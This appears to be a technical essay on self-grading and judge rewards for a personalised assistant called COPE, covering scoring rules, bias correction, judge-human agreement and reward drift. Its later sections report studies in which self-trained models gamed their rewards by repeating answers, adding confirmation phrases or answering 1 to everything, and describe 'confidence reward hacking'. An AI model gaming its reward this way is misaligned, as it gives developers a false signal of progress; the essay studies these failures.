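A grader could give each possible grade a probability instead of choosing one. The developer would then use the expected grade, 1.55 for Ana's itinerary, as the proxy reward. This is easy with many language models because they compute a probability for every possible next token, including the digits 0 to 3.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared two ways of getting a score from four LLM judges. The mean score, weighted by the probability the judge gave each score, picked the preferred response more accurately than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that the most likely scores often tie. When Llama 3.1 8B scored responses from 1 to 9, they tied in 35% of pairs, and the mean still identified the better response in 69% of those ties.

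Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring narrowed the spread of its probabilities and often made it less accurate. For the same Llama model, using the mean raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% without an explanation, but only from 69.6% to 72.7% with one. COPE's grader also writes before it grades, so much of its uncertainty may be gone by the time it gives a grade. However, none of these judges was predicting one person's taste, and a guess at Ana's comment may be more useful than a general explanation.

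Taking the mean won't help if training has already pushed nearly all the probability onto one grade. A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving the best expected score to a forecaster that reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *a* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

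*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The final term does not depend on *q*, so the best choice is *q* = *p*. With the absolute difference |*q* − *a*|, the expected score would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is linear in *q*, so the best choice is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when it is below. For example, a forecaster that thinks an event is 60% likely would score best by claiming it is certain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of a recently proposed reward based on absolute differences.

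For COPE's four grades, the Brier score becomes

Σ (*q*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

where *q*ₖ is the stated probability of grade *k*, and *a*ₖ is 1 for the grade the user gave and 0 for the others. A simpler option would keep the single grade but penalise the squared distance from the real one. The expected penalty for Ana's itinerary would then be 4.15 for a self-grade of 0, 2.05 for 1, 1.95 for 2 and 3.85 for 3. The best self-grade would be 2, the whole number closest to 1.55. If the model could answer with a decimal, 1.55 itself would be best.

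*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes another small change. Rewarding a model with 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one trains accuracy but, according to the paper, will probably make the model overconfident. Subtracting the probability that the model gave to its choice makes the reward improve the Brier score on average. The paper also notes that when the correct label is known, developers can train on the scoring rule directly instead of using trial and error. COPE's developers have the real grade for every rated response, so they could train the final grade this way, but they would still need another method to train the guess at the comment that comes before it.

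Damani and colleagues tested the Brier score in training. Their model answered each question and stated its confidence. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, this lowered the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other datasets, it lowered the average calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, still much higher than on HotpotQA. A grader that is well calibrated about Ana's taste in food could therefore still be overconfident about her taste in hotels.

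Other methods build on the same rule. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score to the tokens a model uses to state its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

A reward that combines correctness with calibrated confidence can favour wrong answers. With the reward used by Damani and colleagues, an answer that has probability *p* of being right and a matching confidence earns *p*² on average, so answers that are more likely to be right always earn more. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with near-zero confidence, earns about 0, so the model does better by being deliberately wrong. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found that it can happen in practice.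 They prove that adding the Brier score is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of correctness.

COPE avoids the direct form of this problem by rewarding grading and responding separately, so a response gets no reward for being easy to grade. Developers who replaced COPE's grading reward with a proper scoring rule would need to keep the two rewards separate.

A better scoring rule also doesn't supply more ratings. The factual questions in these experiments had known answers, so every training example could be used to correct the model's confidence. Ana's 13 ratings may be enough to train a grader to report its uncertainty about her preferences, but too few to remove that uncertainty.

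### Correcting the average with real ratings

Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach and accepts that the grader may be biased. It uses the rated cases to measure the average error and then subtracts that error from the average self-grade. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, each additional case scored by the model then makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which for self-grades is

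estimated average rating = mean of *ĝ* on unrated cases − mean of (*ĝ* − *g*) on rated cases

Suppose the model's self-grades for Ana's unrated responses average 2.1. On the responses she did rate, its self-grades average 2.0 and her real grades average 1.6. The self-grades are therefore 0.4 too high on average, and the corrected estimate for the unrated responses is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7.

The correction is imprecise when it is fitted to few ratings. If Ana has given 13 ratings, and the differences between the self-grades and her grades have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of the correction is 0.8/√13, or about 0.22. A 95% interval for the model's average error then runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so her ratings are compatible with self-grades that are unbiased and with self-grades that are almost a full grade too high on average.

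In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for this kind of correction, so his software would not report a result for Ana. He also recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and the human ones, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The correction is still needed when agreement is strong. In his simulations, false positives from statistical tests on uncorrected scores were often most likely when agreement between judge and humans was "almost perfect".

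Pooling users makes the correction much more precise. If the differences varied by the same amount, using the ratings of all COPE's users would reduce the standard error to about 0.014 at *p* = 0.25, and it would still be only 0.07 at *p* = 0.01. But the pooled correction measures the grader's average error across users, so the grader could still score responses too high for Ana and too low for Ben. The formula also assumes that the rated cases are a random sample, which is true of COPE's simulation but not of real users.

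The correction removes the average error but leaves large errors in individual rewards. In the earlier example, Ben's recipe received a self-grade of 3 when he privately thought it deserved 1. Subtracting 0.4 gives 2.6, which is still far too high. In Ana's example, the root-mean-square error would fall only from 0.89 to 0.80, because most of the error varies from one response to the next. Subtracting the same amount from every self-grade also leaves their order unchanged. The critic would soon adapt to the lower average, and the policy would learn almost the same things as before.

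The same idea can nevertheless correct the training signal as a whole. A policy update is an average over many responses, so a developer could keep the self-grade as the reward for unrated responses and use

*ĝ* + (*g* − *ĝ*)/*p*

for rated ones. If every response has the same chance *p* of getting a rating, the expected reward for any response is exactly *g*, however poor the self-grade is. Under COPE's rule, the expected reward is *p* × *g* + (1 − *p*) × *ĝ*. At *p* = 0.25, three quarters of any error in the self-grade remains.

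This correction makes individual rewards much noisier. Ana's Vienna itinerary had a real grade of 2 and a self-grade of 1. At *p* = 0.25 its reward would be 1 + 1/0.25 = 5, above the top of the scale, and at *p* = 0.01 it would be 101. Such rewards make sense only when averaged over many responses. When ratings are rare, a few of these large rewards would dominate each update, so a developer might reasonably prefer some bias to that much noise.

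Researchers have begun to correct bias during training as well as in evaluation. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adjusts preference training for systematic differences between an AI judge and people, and reports better results than simply mixing human and AI-generated labels. COPE mixes real ratings and self-grades in this simple way, although the paper's method trains on comparisons between responses and is designed for people in general.

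### Leaving out uncertain grades

A developer can also train only on self-grades that are likely to be right. The model's most likely grade for Ana's itinerary with the short flight has a probability of only 0.40, so the model would abstain and the policy would receive no reward.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, show how to choose the cut-off for a judge that marks factual answers as correct or incorrect. The judge gives a verdict only when its uncertainty *U* is no higher than a threshold *t*. The error rate among the verdicts it gives is

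*R*(*t*) = E[*W* | *U* ≤ *t*]

where *W* is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Badshah and colleagues count the errors on a separate set of labelled examples and calculate an upper confidence limit for *R*(*t*). They then choose a threshold that lets the judge give as many verdicts as possible while keeping this limit below a chosen maximum, such as 20%. The approach draws on conformal risk control, a family of methods that use held-out data to limit errors without assuming a particular statistical distribution.

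The guarantee needs more labels than most users would provide. If the judge makes no errors in *m* accepted cases, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). Even if the model had predicted all 13 of Ana's ratings perfectly, this limit would be 20.6%, so a developer could not guarantee an error rate below 20%. That would take 14 error-free cases, and guaranteeing a rate below 10% would take 29.

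Pooling helps here too. If the model was confident about 40 of the 64 or so responses rated in a COPE session at *p* = 0.25, and wrong about two of the 40, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 15%. The guarantee would cover users as a group, so the model could still be wrong about Ana much more often. The guarantee would also apply only to the version of the model that produced those grades. COPE updates its model after every session, so the developer would have to check the threshold against new ratings each time.

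Abstaining also reduces what the policy can learn, because a policy trained only on confident grades would keep practising what the model already knows about the user. In one test by Badshah and colleagues, with a maximum error rate of 20%, a judge with 14 billion parameters gave a verdict from its own knowledge in only about 45% of cases. For the rest, it searched the web and tried again. A web search can't show what Ana thinks of her itinerary. The closest substitute would be her comments on similar responses, but those are missing where the grader is most uncertain.

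Grades can also be filtered without any ratings. A model trained by DPO contains a second, implicit reward, *β* log(π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)), which is higher for responses that training has made more probable. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with the model's explicit judgements during self-rewarding training. The two ranked the responses differently in about half of all pairs, roughly the rate expected by chance.

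Zhou and colleagues then trained the two rewards to agree and kept only the pairs on which they did. After three rounds, the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2.0 had risen from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. In the last round, the win rate was 22.7% without the training for agreement and 22.4% without filtering the pairs. On a separate benchmark with known preferences, the rewards were also more accurate when they agreed than either was alone.

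COPE could use a similar check, since it keeps a reference model that it can use to calculate an implicit reward. However, the explicit and implicit rewards would not be independent. If Ana doesn't like flying but the grader gives flights high grades, training on those grades also raises the implicit reward for flights, so the two rewards would agree even though both are wrong.

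## How well do self-grades match what users think?

Cao and colleagues compared the assistant's self-grades with the simulated users' real grades on the held-out tasks. They ran the assistant twice on the same requests, which gave 1,133 pairs in which the same user had graded both responses, and checked whether the self-grades ranked the two responses in the same order as the user. This is a sensible test because the order of the grades matters most for training the policy.

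The user gave both responses the same grade in 710 pairs, so those pairs had no correct order to predict. The other 423 pairs divide as follows.

| Order of the self-grades | Pairs | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the user's | 207 | 48.9% |
| Opposite to the user's | 78 | 18.4% |
| Tied | 138 | 32.6% |

The paper's main figure is 72.6%, which is 207 out of the 285 pairs in which the self-grades differed. Counting the 138 ties as failures lowers it to 207 out of 423, or 48.9%. Comparing that with the 50% expected from a coin toss is unfair to the self-grades, because a coin toss never produces a tie. If a coin settled the ties, the self-grades would be right in about 207 + 69 = 276 pairs, or 65%, which is a fairer number to compare with 50%.

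A tie gives the policy nothing to learn from, and a reversal trains it in the wrong direction. The self-grades would push the policy in the right direction in 207 pairs and in the wrong direction in 78, a net gain of 129. Real grades would have pushed it in the right direction in all 423. If every pair counts equally, the self-grades supply about 30% of the guidance that real grades would. They are useful when averaged over many responses but unreliable for any single response.

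Cao and colleagues attribute the ties to the coarseness of the four-grade scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because the user gave these responses different grades on the same scale. The reward for grading may also contribute, since it encourages the model to default to one grade when it is uncertain.

The counts also omit the self-grades for the 710 pairs that the user rated as ties. If the model often gave those responses different grades, it would be rewarding distinctions that the user didn't make. A single set of counts also can't show how quickly accuracy falls as ratings become rarer.

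### Why the correlation of 0.81 is weaker evidence

Cao and colleagues also averaged the self-grades and the users' scores across users at each step, and correlated the two series. The correlation was 0.81 during training and 0.71 on held-out runs.

Average self-grades can correlate strongly with users' average scores across sessions even if the grader can't tell a good response from a bad one. Suppose it gave every response in a session the same grade and raised that grade a little each session. If the responses were improving, users' average scores would rise too, and the two averages would correlate strongly. Averaging also hides individual errors. If single self-grades are off by about 0.8 of a grade, and the errors are independent and average zero, the mean over 256 users is off by only about 0.8/√256, or 0.05.

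The held-out correlation is stronger evidence, since the model doesn't train on those tasks and a shared upward trend can't explain the result. However, users go through their subject areas in alphabetical order, so most requests in each step come from one or a few areas. A correlation of 0.71 may mean only that the model recognises which areas it handles badly. Neither correlation shows whether self-grades are too high, because adding half a grade to all of them would leave both correlations unchanged.

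### A human annotator and a second simulator

To check whether COPE had merely learned to score well with Qwen-Flash, Cao and colleagues asked one person to compare 204 pairs of responses from COPE and T-PAP. T-PAP uses a written profile instead of an embedding. The annotator saw the user's demographic details and relevant preferences, the request, and the two responses in random order, but no rubrics or scores. The annotator preferred COPE in 120 pairs and T-PAP in 36, and called 48 ties. COPE won 77% of the pairs that weren't ties and 59% of all pairs.

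This makes it unlikely that COPE's lead over T-PAP exists only in Qwen-Flash's scoring. It provides little evidence about the self-grades, since both methods train on them and the annotator gave no grades to compare them with. The annotator was also not the user, and with only one annotator, it is unknown whether a second would have agreed.

The size of the win is a little puzzling, since the two methods' average scores at this feedback probability were close, at 4.69 and 4.47 out of 10. The count could be this lopsided if the winning method was slightly better in most pairs, or if this annotator liked some difference in style that the rubrics don't measure.

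COPE also came first when DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user, but DeepSeek-V3 provided both the training ratings and the final scores. This shows that COPE can learn to satisfy a stricter judge from another developer, but not that a model trained on one judge's ratings would satisfy the other. Testing that would require training with Qwen-Flash and scoring with DeepSeek-V3.

Agreement between language models is also weak evidence that people would agree, because models can share the same mistakes. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three annotators and five models which facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 between models, 0.43 between annotators, and only 0.30 between models and annotators. Each annotator considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models chose 40% to 60%.

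### Whose judgement counts as correct?

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap for complete responses. They took users from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had each of the five models answer requests with and without facts about the user. To give personalisation its best chance, they supplied only facts that the annotators had considered relevant. The annotators then compared the two responses on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the generic one) to 5 (strong preference for the personalised one).

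The annotators rated the personalised response no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Their average rating was 3.18, barely above indifference, while the same five models averaged 3.41 to 4.02 as judges. The correlation between each judge's ratings and the annotators' average ranged from 0.11 to 0.38.

These correlations look less poor given that the annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. If a fourth person agreed with the three annotators as well as they agreed with one another, that person's ratings would correlate with their average at about 0.33/√((1 + 2 × 0.33)/3), or 0.44. The best judges came fairly close to 0.44, while the worst fell far short. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the annotators' ratings reached only about 0.3.

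*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026) reports much closer agreement. The study collected 419 judgements from nine computer science graduate students, who read a user profile and chose the more personalised and useful of two responses to the same request. An LLM judge chose the same response as the majority of the students in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

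In both studies the people were strangers to the user, so that can't explain the difference between the results. One likely cause is the difficulty of the comparisons. Li and colleagues used responses from two small models before and after training. Training had raised the average score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 5.59 to 7.27 out of 10, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to decide whether personalisation had improved a response at all. High agreement is also common when personal taste isn't involved. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with people 89% of the time on ordinary benchmark prompts, but the paper reports inconclusive results on personalised prompts.

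Neither study shows how often the judges were right about the user, which researchers can learn only from the user's own answer. An annotator and a model that read the same profile can reach the same conclusion about Ana, and she may disagree with both.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave four language models a description of a real person and two possible answers, and asked which one that person had given or preferred. GPT-4, the strongest of the four, was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

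One easy dataset, made up of Reddit posts written to reveal a personal detail such as the writer's age, raises that average. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on it, but 72.8% on people's preferences between chatbot responses, 63.5% on their answers to opinion surveys and 59.1% on their reactions to upsetting news stories. The average for these three is 65%.

Dong and colleagues also gave 300 of the survey questions to crowd workers, with three people reading each description. The majority answer was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 on the same questions. A study that treated the crowd workers' answers as correct could have reported high agreement between them and GPT-4, even though each was wrong about the actual respondents more than a third of the time.

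Current models may do better than GPT-4, but the crowd workers' results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the descriptions. You can't tell from Ana's age, job and education whether she would rather take a train. COPE has an advantage because its grader learns from each user's own ratings, so it doesn't have to infer their tastes from demographic details.

### When a judge is sure of itself

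Dong and colleagues then asked the models to state how certain they were, from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80, it was right about 80% of the time on the survey questions and 90% of the time on the chatbot preferences. It was this certain in only 16% and 12% of cases respectively, so a developer who trained only on such grades would discard most of the data.

Weaker models gave less useful estimates. On the survey questions, GPT-3.5 was right 57% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 58% when it wasn't. Developers can train a model to report its uncertainty more accurately, but a small assistant may not be able to do so without that training.

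GPT-4 can also be highly certain without knowing much about the person. When Dong and colleagues removed everything from the descriptions except religion, the number of survey questions on which GPT-4 was highly certain fell from 480 to 10. It should fall, since religion alone is a poor guide to most opinions. On the chatbot preferences, the number fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right in 88% of those cases. Dong and colleagues explain that one response was often so much better that nearly anyone would have chosen it.

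The same explanation could account for part of COPE's 72.6%. If one of Ana's two itineraries is vague and the other is detailed, a grader can score the detailed one higher without using any information about her. Cao and colleagues could estimate how much of the accuracy is personal by having the model grade Ana's responses with Ben's embedding. If it still ordered about 73% of the decided pairs correctly, the self-grade would mostly be measuring general quality. They report no such test, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how much the grader had learned about individual users in this simulation.

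### Mistakes that the model can't see

A model can also misjudge responses when personal taste isn't involved, because if it doesn't know enough to write a correct answer, it may not know enough to recognise one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) studied this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by having models revise flawed answers with and without a user's comment.

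The flawed answers came from two sources. For the first set, Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. It used four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential step, which gave 2,000 flawed answers. It also wrote a short comment for each, in the style of a user explaining how to fix it. The second set had 1,000 real complaints from users' conversations with chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with the comment and once without.

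A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the comment and judged whether each revision had fixed the problem. It then compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The table's last column includes only cases where the revision made with the comment fixed the problem and the other did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

| Model revising the answers | Flaws | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
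|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

The comments helped both models, especially the smaller one. (For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, somewhat lower than the figures in its tables.) But the judge often failed to recognise the improvement. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions after real complaints, the judge chose the corrected answer in only 34% of cases and the uncorrected one in 63%.

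Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the judge favoured more polished answers. In the planted set, revisions made with a comment more often corrected the content, while those made without one more often changed tone or formatting. A reader who doesn't know what the user complained about may reasonably prefer the tidier answer.

The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. When human annotators checked whether revisions had fixed the problem, their verdicts agreed well with Gemini 3.1 Pro's for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but poorly for real complaints (kappa 0.24). Some of the supposed mistakes in the 34% and 54% figures may therefore have been reasonable choices by the judge. Gemini 3 Flash's 54.6% on planted errors is based on more reliable labels and is still barely better than chance.

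The judge did much better on Qwen3-8B's planted errors, probably because many errors that were too hard for Qwen3-8B were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To test this idea, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini 3 Flash chose the fixed answer in 87.7% of cases when it had been able to fix the same error unaided, but in 72.2% when it had needed the comment. Some errors may be harder for all models, so this doesn't prove that the same gap in knowledge causes a model to fail at both fixing and judging an error. Whatever the cause, the overlap is a problem for self-grading because it means the model's grades are least reliable on the requests it handles worst.

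When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose the fixed answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-8B had failed to fix any of these errors by itself, yet it could often identify the correct version. A model that can identify better answers than it usually writes can learn something from its own grades.

But Qwen3-8B had a correct version to recognise only because it had received a comment on what to change. For an unrated request in COPE, the policy has to produce the better response without that help. If it never suggests a train to Ana, the grader can't reward that suggestion, however accurate its grades are.

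### What the study implies for personal taste

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out purely personal feedback, and it kept 47.9% of the complaints. In their example of personal feedback, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The complaint is useful for that user but doesn't show that the recipe was wrong for others. As far as the filter worked, the judging failures in the study therefore concern problems that should matter to any user.

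Violations of personal preferences should be harder to detect than general errors when the judge has no information about the user. With enough care or knowledge, a judge might detect a missing step in a program, but it can't identify a cheese sauce as a mistake if nobody has mentioned that the user is vegan.

COPE's grader has an advantage over these judges, which received no personal information and no training for the task. The warning applies most directly to preferences that a user's ratings have not yet revealed, such as those in subjects the user has never rated. In such cases, the model may write the wrong kind of response and also fail to give it a low grade.

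The same experiments suggest that even minimal feedback gives a model information it lacks. Qwen3-8B fixed 59.5% of the planted errors when the comment said only that the answer was wrong, compared with 49.2% without a comment. Ana's thumbs-down provides nearly the same information as that comment. A self-grade can't reliably supply it, because the model often fails to detect that anything is wrong.

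### Do models favour their own habits?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM judges favoured their own outputs. In its simplest form, this bias would do COPE little harm, because the grader grades only the assistant's own responses and would overrate them all equally. A preference for particular habits is a bigger problem, because responses that show those habits more strongly would earn more reward.

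Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a preference. They looked at responses that openly mention a fact about the user, for example by opening with the user's interest in machine learning. Annotators rated these responses only 0.03 higher on the five-point scale than those with no such mention. Several open-weight models rated them clearly higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower.

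Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own responses also rewarded them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned them least, in 5% of its responses, and was the only judge that significantly penalised them.

This correlation comes from only five models, so adding one more could change it a good deal. The judges also rated responses from all five models, so the result concerns shared habits and doesn't isolate how a model treats its own text. Still, a self-grading assistant could plausibly make the same error. It might open Ana's itinerary with a remark about her love of trains and grade itself higher for it, when all she cares about is whether the itinerary includes a train. If Ana and other users rate enough responses with and without such openings, COPE's training should teach the grader to ignore them.

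## Why can the reward drift when ratings are few?

A measurement of how accurately a model grades itself describes one version of the model, and continual training replaces that version after every session. Each update changes both the responses and the grader, because they use the same weights. Reward drift occurs when the gap between the model's self-grades and the user's real judgement grows over successive updates. Real ratings can narrow this gap, so it has more time to grow when users rarely give them.

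### Three causes of a growing gap

Suppose half of the itineraries the assistant writes for Ana use trains and half use flights. Ana would grade the train itineraries 2 on average and the flight itineraries 1. The grader also gives the train itineraries an average of 2, but it gives the flight itineraries 2.2, so its self-grades are 0.6 too high on average.

Some months later, nine in ten itineraries use flights, and the grader gives them 2.5. Ana has since spent a night on an airport floor and would now give flights only 0.8. The average gap has grown by 0.93, to 0.9 × (2.5 − 0.8) = 1.53, for three reasons.

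| Cause | What changed | Increase in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The policy finds responses that the grader overrates | Flights rise from 50% to 90% of itineraries | 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 |
| The grader changes | Its average grade for flights rises from 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| The user's preferences shift | Ana's average grade for flights falls from 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

The average self-grade has risen from 2.1 to 2.45, while Ana's real average has fallen from 1.5 to 0.92. A developer who watched only the self-grades would think the assistant was improving.

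Each cause needs a different check. To see whether the grader has changed, a developer can have it re-grade a fixed set of old responses, which needs no new ratings. A check like this showed that the grader in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* grew more generous. To see whether the policy has moved towards overrated responses, the developer needs fresh ratings of its new responses. A shift in Ana's preferences would show only if she rated an old itinerary again. The last two checks therefore depend on user ratings, which are scarce.

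### From one wrong grade to the next response

When a self-grade for a flight is too high, the policy becomes more likely to propose another flight, which the grader will probably overrate too. As the policy proposes more flights, it proposes fewer train itineraries, so Ana has fewer chances to give one a good rating.

COPE never trains the grader to reproduce its own self-grades, which removes one direct way for errors to accumulate. But because the grader shares its weights with the policy, it can change even when nobody has rated anything. This may improve the grader. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, and found that a grader sharing its weights with the policy led to higher accuracy than a fixed grader did. As the policy became better at searching, the grader could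 use the same skill to check answers. It is less clear what the model would learn from writing more itineraries for Ana that would help it grade them.

Self-grades can be useful early in training and harmful later, even if the grader's errors stay the same. Suppose the quality of responses has a standard deviation of 0.8 of a grade, and the grader's errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. Half the variance in self-grades then comes from real differences in quality. As the policy improves, its responses become more alike in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.2, errors account for 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%, of the variance, and the policy learns mostly from the grader's mistakes.

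### A simple model of error and correction

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the balance depends on the feedback probability.

Let *b* be the average amount by which the grader overrates the responses that the policy currently writes for Ana. An update after an unrated interaction adds *a* to *b*, and an update after a rated one removes a fraction *c* of it. The expected value of *b* after the next update is *p*(1 − *c*)*b* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *a*), which simplifies to

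(1 − *pc*)*b* + (1 − *p*)*a*

The overrating stops growing when the expected correction, *pcb*, equals the expected new error, (1 − *p*)*a*, so it settles at (1 − *p*)*a*/(*pc*). In the table, the overrating starts at zero, each unrated interaction adds a fiftieth of a grade (*a* = 0.02), and each rating halves the overrating (*c* = 0.5).

| Feedback probability *p* | Overrating after 51 updates | Overrating in the long run |
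|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 3.96 |

The last figure is impossible on a scale from 0 to 3, so corrections at this rate are too weak to keep the error from reaching the top of the scale, which would take about 280 updates.

The overrating also grows more slowly when ratings are rarer. At *p* = 0.25, it covers half the remaining distance to its final value about every five updates, so an experiment of COPE's length would show nearly all of it. At *p* = 0.01, covering half the distance takes about 138 updates, so an experiment with 51 updates would show less than a quarter of the eventual error, and that much might look tolerable.

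These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, every unrated update raises the error by the same amount, but real errors can go either way, and the upward push may weaken or accelerate. The model also requires that ratings arrive at random and that rating a recipe corrects errors about travel as well as rating an itinerary would. With *a* = 0.002, the long-run overrating at *p* = 0.01 would be only 0.4, and Cao and colleagues report no data that could be used to estimate *a* or *c* for COPE.

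The model also follows a single user. Errors that affect everyone should be corrected more often, because at least one of COPE's 256 users would give a rating in about 92% of sessions even at *p* = 0.01. Correcting errors about Ana's own tastes depends mainly on her ratings.

### What happens when self-training continues

The clearest evidence of drift comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, rather than from personal taste. In the experiment closest to self-grading, Rentschler and Roberts (2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After solving each problem, the model read its own solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes".

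When Rentschler and Roberts trained a model using its own grades as the reward, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely matching a run that rewarded correct answers. They then repeated the self-graded run with much longer training. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to repeat its final answer and to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever one is asked to confirm.

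Such failures can also occur when the grader doesn't change. In the shorter runs, a frozen copy of Qwen3 worked about as well as a grader that changed with the policy. But with frozen graders from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined. Since these graders were fixed, the policy must have found wrong solutions that they overrated.

Using several graders does not always prevent drift. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from Qwen3 itself and three frozen models, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy learned templates that most of the graders accepted. A developer who added three more models to check Ana's itineraries could have the same problem if they all rewarded the same flourishes.

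Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, based the reward on agreement among a model's solutions instead of an explicit grade. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned 1 if its answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. On two sets of problems, the best accuracy was about as high as when the reward used true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy improved for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, just as the self-assigned reward jumped.

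By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text and giving the answer 1 to every problem. This earns a high reward because all 32 answers to a problem match the majority. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticise rewards based only on final answers for this reason. They instead reward solutions whose intermediate steps point consistently to their own conclusion, and report accuracy close to that of training with true answers. But the steps can all point to the same flight even if Ana doesn't want it.

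Collapse was much less likely when the labels could not change. Before training, Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's most common answer to each problem, then used those answers as the labels throughout. Accuracy was comparable to the best achieved by ordinary self-training.

This result differs from the decline under frozen graders because a stored answer exists before the policy writes anything, so the policy's wording cannot affect it. A frozen grader still has to assess each new solution, and the solution's wording can cause grading errors. Freezing COPE's grader would therefore remove one cause of drift, but the policy could still exploit the grader's existing mistakes. Stored answers would not work for Ana's itineraries, which can be good in many ways.

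Shafayat and colleagues also avoided collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO, even after three passes through the data. The average self-assigned reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little more to gain from exploiting it. They could identify the easy problems without true answers by choosing those where the original model's solutions agreed most often. A similar filter for a personal assistant would favour requests the assistant was already confident about.

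Another remedy was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so labelling 1% of the training problems was enough to find a good stopping point. A continually updated assistant never finishes training, but its developer could use held-out ratings in the same way to decide when to restore an earlier version.

The supply of new data seems to matter too. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of a single maths competition, accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem and had nothing more to learn, whereas a stream of new problems keeps rewarding any shortcut that works on all of them. A personal assistant also receives a stream of new requests.

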